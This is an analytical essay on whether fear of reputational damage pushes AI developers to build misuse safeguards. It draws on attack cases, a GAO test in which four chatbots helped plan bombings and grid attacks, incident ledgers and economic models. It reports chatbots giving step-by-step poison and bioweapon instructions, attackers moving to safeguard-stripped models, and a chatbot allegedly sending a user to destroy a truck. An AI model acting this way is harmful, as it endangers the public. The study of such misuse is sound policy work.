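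According to The New Republic, GNET has documented at least five cases of lone extremists consulting chatbots before attacks, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. A later GNET article adds the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs and the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A Small Wars Journal article (2025) on a database of plots from 2025 found that plotters had used AI to learn about explosives and how to avoid detection, to produce images of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation.

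These collections leave out anyone who was never caught, as do the session logs that researchers have recovered from hackers. In the cases described here, police had identified the attacker or suspect before the public learned which chatbot he used.

### India's ricin case

The best-documented biological plot with a reported AI element is much less clear. In November 2025 police in Gujarat arrested Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad, and accused him of trying to make the poison ricin for an Islamic State group. They seized four mobile phones and two laptops from him and two alleged accomplices. In The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe*, officials cite his "AI searches", along with equipment and raw materials from his home, as signs that he was trying to make ricin. Investigators believe he had not managed to isolate it. His lawyer says a stranger lured him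 into the castor oil business and that he never possessed ricin.

"AI searches" could refer to any chatbot, or to a search engine that writes its own summaries. Inc. says that officials recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history, and it credits The Indian Express for this. Because that account is second-hand, it would be unfair to OpenAI to treat it as established. A court might eventually see the records. But the National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism force, blamed handlers abroad and did not mention AI in its 2026 statement announcing the charges, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*.

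The handlers also make it harder to establish the model's role. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*, police recovered chats from the suspects' phones in which someone in Pakistan sent detailed instructions for preparing the poison. If so, the doctor had a human adviser as well as any chatbot, and chemical tests on what he produced could not show whose advice he followed.

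### What OpenAI knew and the public did not

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Most asked about poisons, according to *WSJ*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the report. The newspaper said ChatGPT had given some users step-by-step instructions, which OpenAI employees described as simple enough for a secondary-school pupil interested in biology. Specialists in biology and counter-terrorism who reviewed the conversations judged some answers lethally accurate.

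Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* also reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, which no US federal law required it to do. One user obtained detailed instructions for making ricin and then wrote of planning to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended that account too, without informing the authorities. Its spokeswoman said the company trains its models to refuse requests that could help people cause harm, tests every model before release and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when it considers a risk to others "imminent and credible". It decides for itself what meets that standard, and the coverage does not explain why this user's stated plan did not meet it.

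The Journal relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the conversations, some of them current or former employees of AI companies. They could not say whether users were trying to make weapons or only testing what the chatbot would answer. The published accounts do not connect any of these users to an attack, but in its published replies OpenAI defended its safeguards without disputing the suspensions or the failure to notify anyone. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, and lowered the rating that autumn.

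OpenAI had the records and had seen enough in them to close the accounts, but the public learned of this from a newspaper. In Dye's model of disclosure, a seller with bad news can pass for an uninformed one. The model does not include employees who talk to journalists. If developers expect leaks, they have a reason to improve their safeguards even when no investigator could trace an attack to them. But a leak requires an employee troubled enough to take the risk. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed its five biological cases itself.

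Conversations from a suspended account may help investigators if the user later carries out an attack, provided that the developer has kept them and the police know to ask for them. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which left nine people dead, OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but the company decided not to alert the Canadian police. The connection became public only after the shooting, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

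### A federal test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the chatbots itself. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to plan an attack with each. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four resisted at some point, but each provided usable information within 12 hours of testing. The GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

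GAO staff checked the results with outside experts, research and site visits, and called the plans "largely viable", but they did not test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports some errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date when the intended event was not taking place. The investigators also did some of the planning themselves, using outside sources and their own experience.

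The GAO's trials are the one physical-attack case in which the public knows the names of all the chatbots before any attack has happened. But the GAO concealed which chatbot produced which plan, and it agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few, and the scenarios too different, to compare the chatbots. The four developers therefore share the bad publicity, much as the whole industry did after Burnham's remarks. If customers could compare developers, a company whose chatbot did badly would have something to lose without anyone being hurt, and the trials could partly replace tracing.

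A test also cannot show which model someone used in a real attack. Kevin Walsh, who directed the GAO's tests of four AI chatbots, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that he expects the report to "come to the fore" if AI ever plays a part in something terrible. Journalists could then name those four chatbots in their coverage, even though the attacker might have used none of them. The GAO tested only popular American services and no open-weight models.

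The developers' handling of the test accounts also matters for police work. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. If a real attacker's chats were deleted in the same way, police who seized his phone might find only part of a conversation and have to ask the developer for the rest.

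All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since. OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer answers, though nobody outside the company has verified this. Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. This is some evidence for reputational deterrence, because the companies responded to embarrassment or at least wanted to be seen responding. But the improvements might have happened anyway, since developers release new models every few months.

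### Would an exhaustive investigation find the model?

If a biological attack killed hundreds of people, the government would assign thousands of officers to the case rather than leave it to a security company searching for exposed servers. It would seize suspects' devices and send legal demands to AI companies within hours. Developers would have strong reasons to cooperate, since they would face public anger and possible prosecution. If a model had played a part, someone would very likely find out. This is a serious objection to the view that misuse goes undetected, but its strength depends on whom the investigators find and what kind of model the attacker used.

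Suppose first that police arrest a woman two days after an attack. Her phone contains months of conversations with a hosted chatbot. Police use a warrant to obtain the developer's copy, which matches hers and shows the times, payment details and model version. The objection is right here, and the model's identity would be about as certain as anything in a criminal case. She could have tried to hide it by deleting her conversations or using someone else's account, but she would also have had to avoid leaving other traces, such as notes or a payment to the developer.

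The public might still wait a long time for the evidence. Police often withhold it until a trial, and a guilty plea can keep most of it from ever coming out in court. On 10 November 2025, a car bomb killed 11 people near Delhi's Red Fort. India's National Investigation Agency filed its charge sheet, which included an allegation about ChatGPT, six months later, on 14 May 2026.

In the second invented case, someone mails contaminated letters, as in 2001, and police have no suspect. They could ask developers to search users' conversations for anything relevant, much as police have already done with web searches. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, police got a warrant for Google's records of who had looked up the address, which led them to the suspects. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence.

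Searching for conversations about a pathogen is much harder than searching for one address. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, or 225 billion over 90 days. If a filter wrongly flagged one request in a million, investigators would have 225,000 false alarms from one company, many of them from students, nurses and novelists. They would do better to start with users whom developers had already suspended. OpenAI's few hundred accounts would be a short list compared with the more than 10,000 interviews that the FBI conducted in the anthrax case. The list would help only if the attacker's questions had been alarming enough for a filter to catch, the account led to a real person and the developer still held the records. Otherwise, investigators might be unable to name a model or rule one out.

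The third attacker runs an open-weight model on a laptop at home. If police arrest him with the laptop intact, they can search it as Murtuza searched his test machines. If he has encrypted or destroyed it, they have to hope that he confesses or has told a friend. If they never identify him, their legal powers won't help, because there is no company to send a demand to. He may also have used a version whose safeguards a stranger had removed. The original developer could then reasonably say that it released the model with safeguards in place.

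The objection therefore holds for the first attacker, partly for the second, and hardly at all for the third unless police reach the laptop in time. A careful attacker can choose to act like the third. According to Antena 3's summary, the Journal raised the same concern about cheap, adaptable open models from Chinese developers.

It also assumes that the authorities recognise an attack. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, caught salmonella, and health officials at first suspected careless food handling. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török et al., 1997) reports that members of a religious commune had deliberately contaminated the food. A criminal investigation established this only about a year later, after the commune had split and its leader had accused former associates. After a similar delay today, many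 chat records would have expired. A single poisoning, such as the one the ChatGPT user spoke of, could pass for a natural death and prompt no inquiry.

### Proving that the advice made a difference

A recovered conversation proves that the attacker asked and the model answered, but not that the answer contributed to the attack, because the attacker might have learned the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI made this argument after the Las Vegas explosion, pointing out that the information was public. That is relevant, but public information can still take weeks to find, understand and check, and a chatbot can reduce that to an evening. Livelsberger had trained for years as a Green Beret, an elite US Army soldier, and the logs are not enough to tell whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

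In the Red Fort bombing case, ChatGPT was allegedly one of several sources the group used. According to Mint's *Delhi Red Fort blast*, the NIA alleges that one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make rockets, which the group then tested in a forest. The weapon that killed people was a car bomb. Wani allegedly bought parts for its trigger online, but the reported allegations tie ChatGPT only to the rockets. The driver of the car had allegedly done his own research on rockets and advised Wani. *Red Fort blast accused's device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA* (Kumar, 2026) reports that investigators also recovered extremist manuals on explosives. With so many other sources, the group might well have managed without the chatbot. Mint's headline nevertheless puts the blast and the ChatGPT query side by side, and few readers would separate the two.

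The GAO test raised the same difficulty, even though the investigators knew every prompt and answer. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or had found elsewhere. Anthropic objected that the test could not measure "uplift", or causal contribution, without a comparison group. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* gives both companies' responses. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.

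A controlled comparison would randomly give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, and set them the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task. Suppose that 5 of 100 succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. About ten of those 15 successes, or two thirds, are then more than one would expect without the model. For a person who used the model and succeeded, the probability that it made the difference is at least

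(0.15 − 0.05) / 0.15 = 0.67

This would meet the English civil standard of "more likely than not". If 10 of 100 had succeeded without the model, the figure would be only 0.33, and a claimant would need other evidence.

A court would still have to decide whether the attacker resembled the volunteers. A figure from a trial of beginners would be a poor estimate for a doctor with laboratory equipment or a man receiving instructions from abroad. The developer would also have to accept that the trial had tested the right version of its model on the right task. Testing the right task would be hard because ethics committees will not let volunteers practise a real attack.

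Biological weapons make the comparison harder, since knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. It also cites scientists who doubt that chatbots make such weapons easy to produce, because creating a viable virus takes equipment, specialist knowledge and repeated practical work. According to GNET, developers similarly deny that published examples "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. If a novice with a chatbot did succeed, however, the same argument would count against the developer, because the harder the work normally is for beginners, the less likely it is that this one would have succeeded without the chatbot.

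Pointing out that the same information is in textbooks does not answer a claim that a chatbot encouraged an attack. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. In a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas in Florida, his family alleges that Google's Gemini sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck and its witnesses. He found no truck, and later killed himself. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play. A textbook could not have addressed Gavalas by name, answered his doubts and given him an errand. In such a case the conversation is the main evidence of cause, though a court would still have to ask how ill he already was and what he would have done without it.

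## How often a model is named, and what that does to the incentive

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of cyber attacks built by the security writer Daniel Miessler, allows a rough estimate of how often the model used in an attack is identified. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, with a model named for 119 of them (41%). Recovered session logs and police files can't be used for this estimate because they come from attackers who were careless or caught.

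### What the ledger counts

Each entry in Miessler's ledger is one operation that a developer, a security company, a government or the press has written about, and in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. Miessler (2026) explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, the newsletter that introduced the ledger, that he records the model, what the AI did and the sources, and grades the evidence. He also says he has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong.

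Miessler grades each attack by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. He rates 146 "confirmed", meaning that the developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator reported the use of AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts or the developer's own records. He rates 110 "strong", meaning that a credible security company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as code that looks machine-written. The other 33 are "suspected", often on the word of a single secondary source or the attacker. The grades don't cover which model was used, so an attack can be "confirmed" without anyone knowing the model.

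Of the 289 attacks, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and Miessler knows of the remaining 31 only through an incident database. So four in five attacks have no second published account to check the first against.

The ledger includes faked voices and faces as well as hacking. Such fakes account for all five entries for 2023 and at least ten of the 27 for 2024, including calls in which criminals imitated a chief executive. People deceived by a cloned voice rarely learn what software produced it, so these entries probably lower the share with a named model. If 40 of the 289 entries involved fakes and none of those had a named model, the share among the rest would be 48%.

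Developers' misuse reports raise the share of attacks with a named model, because an attack that enters the ledger through such a report nearly always includes a model's name. At least eight of the 27 attacks from 2024 have ChatGPT in their titles, and OpenAI disclosed all eight. The 41% therefore partly reflects how often developers choose to publish.

The largest distortion is that unnoticed attacks are missing. The ledger includes a warning that its figures show "what got noticed and written up, which is not the same as what happened". If there were actually ten times as many attacks as the ledger records, and nobody named a model in any of the missing ones, the true share of attacks with a named model would be about 4%.

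Nobody knows the real multiple, but there are signs that it is large. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study were only a subset of one year's bans. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, found about 1,000 suspicious servers that had been online since October 2026. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, and the article mentions only one server with traces of a named developer's product, an Anthropic programming tool. One attack can involve many accounts and servers, so neither figure is a count of attacks.

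Investigators are also short of time. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* relays a Reuters survey of 16 security companies in which the chief executive of one, Sygnia, said that on a single day in late October it had turned away as many victims as in the whole first half of the year. A victim that cannot hire an investigator is unlikely to learn which model the attackers used. (Two of the companies, Sophos and Huntress, had seen no rise in incidents.)

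Even after examining them, investigators describe many attacks only as "AI-enabled", without naming the model. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation that ran the same automated checks on at least 19 organisations. The security company TrendAI examined the operation in detail and counted 44 agents, but did not identify the models. In another case, AI agents tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. The research lab Transluce found the attempts consistent with activity it had already attributed to OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link them to the company, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

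In other cases somebody probably knows the model's name but has not published it. An organisation reported a breach by an AI agent to Spain's data protection authority, and the AI Incident Database describes the agent as running on "a known language model". IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on a separate ledger in which the company Manifold Security recorded 59 incidents of agents doing harm that their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, although the operator could usually have looked them up. The median delay between the first harmful action and the disclosure was 70 days.

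### Putting numbers on the chain

The five premises of the argument from reputation become a formula if each is given a probability:

expected loss per incident = chance that someone notices the use of AI × chance that someone identifies the model × chance that the finding becomes public with credible proof × chance that the audience blames the developer × cost to the developer if blamed

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The fifth premise, that the developer thinks ahead and acts, in effect assumes that the developer makes this calculation and compares the result with the cost of safeguards.

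For illustration, suppose the four chances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.06, so the developer would be blamed for about one incident in 17. The 0.4 is close to the ledger's 41%, but the ledger does not measure this chance, because the attacks it lists have already passed the first step and reached the public.

Suppose also that being blamed for a serious incident costs the developer $2 billion in lost sales, staff and goodwill. The expected loss per incident is 0.06 × $2 billion, or $120 million. Suppose safeguards that cost $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such an incident from 5% to 2.5%. They would save the developer 0.025 × $120 million, or $3 million a year, so it would lose $17 million a year by buying them. If every chance in the chain were 1, the same safeguards would save 0.025 × $2 billion, or $50 million a year, and the developer would gain $30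 million a year by buying them.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly saving from safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| Someone always notices the use of AI | $6 million |
| Someone always identifies the model | $7.5 million |
| The finding always becomes public with proof | $5 million |
| The audience always blames the developer | $6 million |
| Being blamed costs $10 billion | $15 million |
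| Yearly chance of an incident falls from 20% to 10% | $12 million |
| All four chances are 1 | $50 million |

Only the last change in the table makes the safeguards pay for themselves. To break even, the four chances multiplied together must reach 0.4, or about 0.8 each if they are equal. Raising any two to 1 saves at most $15 million, which is not enough. Raising any three to 1 is enough, but if identification is the one left unchanged, the saving is exactly the $20 million needed.

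Because the terms multiply, a 10% rise in any of them increases the saving by 10%, but some can rise further than others. Identification has the most room to grow of the four chances because it starts lowest, but even it can only grow by a factor of 2.5. The cost of blame has no such ceiling and is the hardest term to guess. At $200 million the safeguards would save $0.3 million a year, and at $20 billion they would save $30 million. Two people who agree about tracing could therefore still disagree about whether reputation works as an incentive, because one expects customers to leave and the other doesn't.

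The formula also gives a dollar value for the incentive to keep fewer records, which Dye's model implied. Without safeguards, the developer expects to lose 5% of $120 million, or $6 million, a year. Safeguards halve that loss, but so does halving any of the four chances. If deleting session logs sooner cut the chance of identification from 0.4 to 0.2, the developer would save the same $3 million a year, probably for far less than the $20 million cost of safeguards.

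### Fear of a small chance

One reply is that companies don't behave like this calculation, and that even a small chance of public disgrace frightens them. The economics of crime has a way to examine that. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the alternatives. Skipping safeguards is not usually a crime, but it has the same structure, with a certain gain now and an uncertain penalty later. If *p* is the probability of punishment, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *Y* the income from the offence and *U* the person's utility, then

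expected utility = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

Raising either the probability of punishment, *p*, or its severity, *f*, deters, but which deters more depends on the person's attitude to risk. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product *pf* matters, so a 6% chance of losing $2 billion is as bad as a 60% chance of losing $200 million. The formula for the developer's expected loss also assumes indifference to risk. Someone who enjoys risk responds more to certainty, and someone who dislikes it responds more to severity. Judges commonly believe that certainty deters criminals more. Becker points out that, if so, criminals on balance like risk, and he cites early studies of American felonies that are consistent with this.

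If developers dislike risk, they will spend more than the $3 million on safeguards. How much more depends on the size of the loss relative to the company's worth. A common model of risk aversion assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. Under this model, a developer worth $10 billion would pay about $3.3 million a year for the safeguards in the example, and one worth $2.5 billion would pay about $6 million. The figure approaches $20 million only if the $2 billion loss would leave the company with almost nothing.

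A more promising version of the reply is that people misjudge small probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used choices between gambles to estimate how much weight people give to each probability, and found that people treat unlikely losses as more likely than they are. In the example, the yearly chance of being blamed is 5% × 0.06, or 0.3%, and safeguards halve it to 0.15%. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, managers would act as if the chance fell from about 1.8% to 1.1%, and would pay roughly $13 million for the safeguards. That is more than four times the original figure and not far below the price. But the experiments used students choosing between sums of money, and Tversky and Kahneman had warned in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events. A board that has never seen a competitor suffer might ignore the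 chance of being blamed.

Becker's analysis also helps explain why policymakers cannot easily compensate for a low chance of detection when the penalty is reputational. When offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money on police by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. But the size of a reputational penalty depends on how customers and newspapers react after the event, and no court can increase it if they underreact.

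### What a developer has to lose

A company can lose the $2 billion in future profits only if it expects to make that much. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models when the threat of losing future profits keeps sellers of ordinary products honest. In the model, a company can sell poor goods at the price of good ones, but customers tell each other at once and never trust it again. Even so, the company cheats if competition has driven prices down to cost, because it then loses no profit when customers leave. It stays honest only if the price is high enough that the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

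Suppose a developer can save $20 million once by leaving out a safeguard, and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. If customers were certain to find out, extra profits of $2 million a year from a good reputation would be enough to deter the developer, because $2 million a year forever is worth $20 million today. If customers find out only six times in 100, the extra profits have to exceed $33 million a year. A market leader with loyal customers might earn that much, but a developer in a price war would not, so its reputation would give it little reason to be careful.

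Carl Shapiro, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), added the time customers take to learn about quality. A company builds its name by selling good products at the price of bad ones until customers notice, then recovers the expense by charging a premium. The premium has to cover the interest on the extra cost of quality over the time customers take to learn. If a unit of service costs $10 with safeguards and $8 without, and customers learn the truth after a year at 10% interest, the premium is 20 cents. If they need five years, it is about $1.22. At the 70-day median in Manifold's ledger, the delay hardly matters. The models break down when customers never find out, because no premium can then make careful work profitable.

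Both models also assume that a bad product harms its buyer. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms other people, so a bank that buys access to one has less reason to pay more for safeguards. It may still do so because it cares about the harm, or because it doesn't want to be named in news coverage. Developers of open-weight models earn no premium on downloads, so misuse can hurt them only through other business, such as hosted versions of the same models.

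### When the whole industry takes the blame

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which company made what they bought. In a footnote, they explain that when customers cannot identify the maker, one company's poor quality reduces future sales for every company in the industry, so the company responsible bears only part of the loss it causes.

Burnham's remarks about the DWP attack had this effect. Suppose that when someone proves that AI was used but nobody identifies the model, the public blames AI companies in general, which costs five developers a total of $500 million, split equally. If the first and third chances stay at 0.5 and 0.6 and the model is never identified, this happens after 30% of incidents. Safeguards that make an incident 2.5 percentage points less likely then save the industry 0.025 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $3.75 million a year, but the developer that paid for them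 saves only $0.75 million. The other four save the remaining $3 million without paying for the safeguards, and the careful developer still pays a fifth of the cost of their mistakes.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Jean Tirole, 1996) models how a shared reputation develops over time. Outsiders see each member's own record only imperfectly and fill the gaps with what they know about the group. Either a good or a bad group reputation can sustain itself. When it is good, members have something to protect, so they behave well. When it is bad, outsiders distrust everyone and members get little credit for behaving well, so the bad behaviour continues, even among newcomers who had no part in starting it. A short scandal can turn a good reputation into a bad one, and recovery may be slow or impossible.

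Tirole's argument depends on how visible individual records are. If outsiders always knew which developer's model an attacker had used, each developer would be judged on its own record, and if they never knew, no developer could distinguish itself by being careful. Judging by the ledger, the reality appears to be somewhere in between, with familiar brands visible much more often than obscure ones. That may put the most pressure on the developers who already publish the most, while the others share the industry's bad reputation but have no visible record of their own.

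### Attackers who change models

So far the calculation assumes that an incident safeguards prevent does not happen at all, but attackers can try another model. Becker notes evidence that criminals switch between offences when the penalties change. Switching models is easier, because many harnesses let the user do it by editing a setting. Miessler keeps an index of 154 open-source harnesses for attacking computer systems. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and investigators have tied seven of those 14 to confirmed breaches.

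OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker known as knaithe, who ran DeepSeek's model in the Hermes Agent harness to scan and attack systems, tasks that Western platforms refused. The account is a machine-written summary of press reports, so its details may be unreliable. The builders of the chikungunya platform similarly sent biology requests to models more permissive than Claude. Attackers can also buy access to the better models. РБК-Україна's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on research by Google's threat intelligence group, reports that underground sellers offer access to both leading and uncensored models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Some of this access comes from stolen company accounts, and the theft has cost some owners more than $100,000 in a day.

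Suppose that one developer's new safeguards turn away 100 attackers. Sixty of them move to an open-weight model, 20 move to a different hosted model, and 20 give up. The developer can no longer be named in any of these attacks, so its incentive is as strong as before, but the number of attacks has fallen by only 20. Suppose also that investigators identify the model in 40% of attacks with hosted models and 10% of attacks with open-weight ones. Before the change, they would have named a model in 40 of the 100 attacks. Afterwards, they would name a model in 14 of the remaining 80, eight with hosted models and six with open-weight ones. Someone reading the public record would see named attacks fall by 65% and might conclude that the safeguards had worked far better than they had.

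The developers who receive the displaced attackers may have little reason to turn them away. DeepSeek's customers and the Chinese government may not care much what a British newspaper writes about a British hospital. A small group that strips the safeguards from someone else's open-weight model and uploads the result under a pseudonym has no brand to damage. For such developers, the harm from blame in the formula is close to zero, and better tracing would not change that.

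Switching models does have drawbacks for the attacker. The Aur0ra hackers and the man whose sessions OALABS read kept going back to the same agents after refusals, which suggests that they thought those agents were better than the alternatives or that refusals were too rare to be worth avoiding. If the strongest hosted models are much better than any model people can download, their safeguards prevent some attacks and weaken the rest. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, and it may already be gone for simple crimes such as phishing emails.

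### One catastrophe against many unseen incidents

The strongest case for reputational deterrence rests on catastrophic attacks rather than ordinary crime. A developer might ignore ransomware cases that nobody traces and still fear an attack that kills thousands of people, because a government would investigate it as thoroughly as it could. The chances in the formula would then be much higher. Suppose the authorities are certain to notice the use of AI, and the chances of identification, public proof and blame are each 0.9, which gives a product of about 0.73. If being blamed would cost the developer $100 billion, and safeguards cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, the expected saving is about $73 million a year. This is more than three times what the safeguards cost and 24 times the saving from the ordinary incidents in the first example.

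The reply is sound for large developers of hosted models, with two reservations. First, the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure, because no such attack has happened. If managers believe that the safeguards reduce the yearly chance of one by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the saving falls to $7.3 million, less than the safeguards cost. Managers under pressure to release a model will find it easy to believe the lower number. Second, a developer that fears a catastrophe will buy filters for questions about pathogens and attacks on power grids, and those filters do little against someone who is writing ransomware.

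The answer changes when the attacker runs an open-weight model at home. If the chance of identifying the model is 0.2 instead of 0.9, safeguards that reduce risk by the same amount save the developer about $16 million, slightly less than they cost. Assuming the same reduction is generous, since anyone with the model's files can try to remove the safeguards.

The incentive changes much more for small companies. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause will take too little care to prevent it, because harm beyond what they own costs them nothing. Shavell was writing about legal damages, but the same limit applies to reputational losses, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $2 billion that faces the same catastrophe risks only $2 billion. The safeguards save it about $1.5 million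 a year, even though its model may be as dangerous as that of a company 50 times its size.

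## What being named has cost developers

The earlier estimate of a developer's expected loss assumed that blame for a serious incident costs $2 billion. Nobody has measured the true figure, but enough harm involving named models has become public since late 2025 to allow a rough check. Departing customers, lawsuits, governments or the press could each hurt a developer, and one may do so without the others.

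### Anthropic's sales after the Claude intrusions

Starting in November 2025, the public learned first that attackers had used Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, then that they had used it in the Mexican government breaches, and then in the Aur0ra attacks.

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly over the same months. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to the Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The news aggregator Particle News puts it at about $47 billion in early May. Weiss Ratings cautions that run rates are not audited, and that Anthropic seems to count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its competitors count only their own share. The filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing supports the general picture.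 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, but this does not show that being named is harmless, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown otherwise. If the publicity reduced its sales by a tenth, for example, its run rate in May would have been about $52 billion without the publicity, instead of $47 billion. Its published figures would still show very fast growth despite that loss of $5 billion a year. Sales also depend on how good the models are and how much computing capacity the company can rent, and Anthropic signed very large contracts for capacity in the same period. Some business customers who disliked the news may still be waiting for their contracts to end.

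Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes this mainly to a run of less popular Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and does not mention hackers.

The one large customer known to have turned away from Claude did so because Anthropic was too strict about how it could be used, not because attackers had used Claude against other governments. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

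Customers have also objected to a measure that helps with tracing. Anthropic insisted on keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and thezvi lists the policy among the reasons for the weaker quarter. Anthropic has therefore lost business over this record-keeping, but not visibly over the misuse that the records would prove.

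The victims did not complain much either. The Mexican agencies that denied the breaches could not credibly blame Anthropic for them, and the Aur0ra victims kept quiet.

### Whether a misuse report can help a developer's image

Anthropic published several of these cases itself, which it might not have done if it had expected heavy losses from them. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) said it had a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. The company may be sincere and also gain from the publicity. Corporate buyers could learn from the GTG-1002 report that Claude could do most of the work of a team of hackers, which is alarming but also demonstrates skill, and that Anthropic's staff had noticed and stopped the hacking. Even critics of the report such as Jen Easterly gave the company credit for coming forward.

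General readers may take it differently. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported on the September cases alongside the news that an Anthropic researcher had resigned two days earlier, saying that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A reader could easily have concluded that the misuse proved him right. The sales figures don't distinguish these reactions, since most of the revenue comes from businesses and developers rather than the general public.

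Anthropic has told investors that it worries about its reputation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's S-1 filing describes GTG-1002 and warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that the filing also lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

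The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is only weak support for the fifth premise of the argument from reputation, that developers anticipate blame, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later, and adding a page takes almost no effort. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

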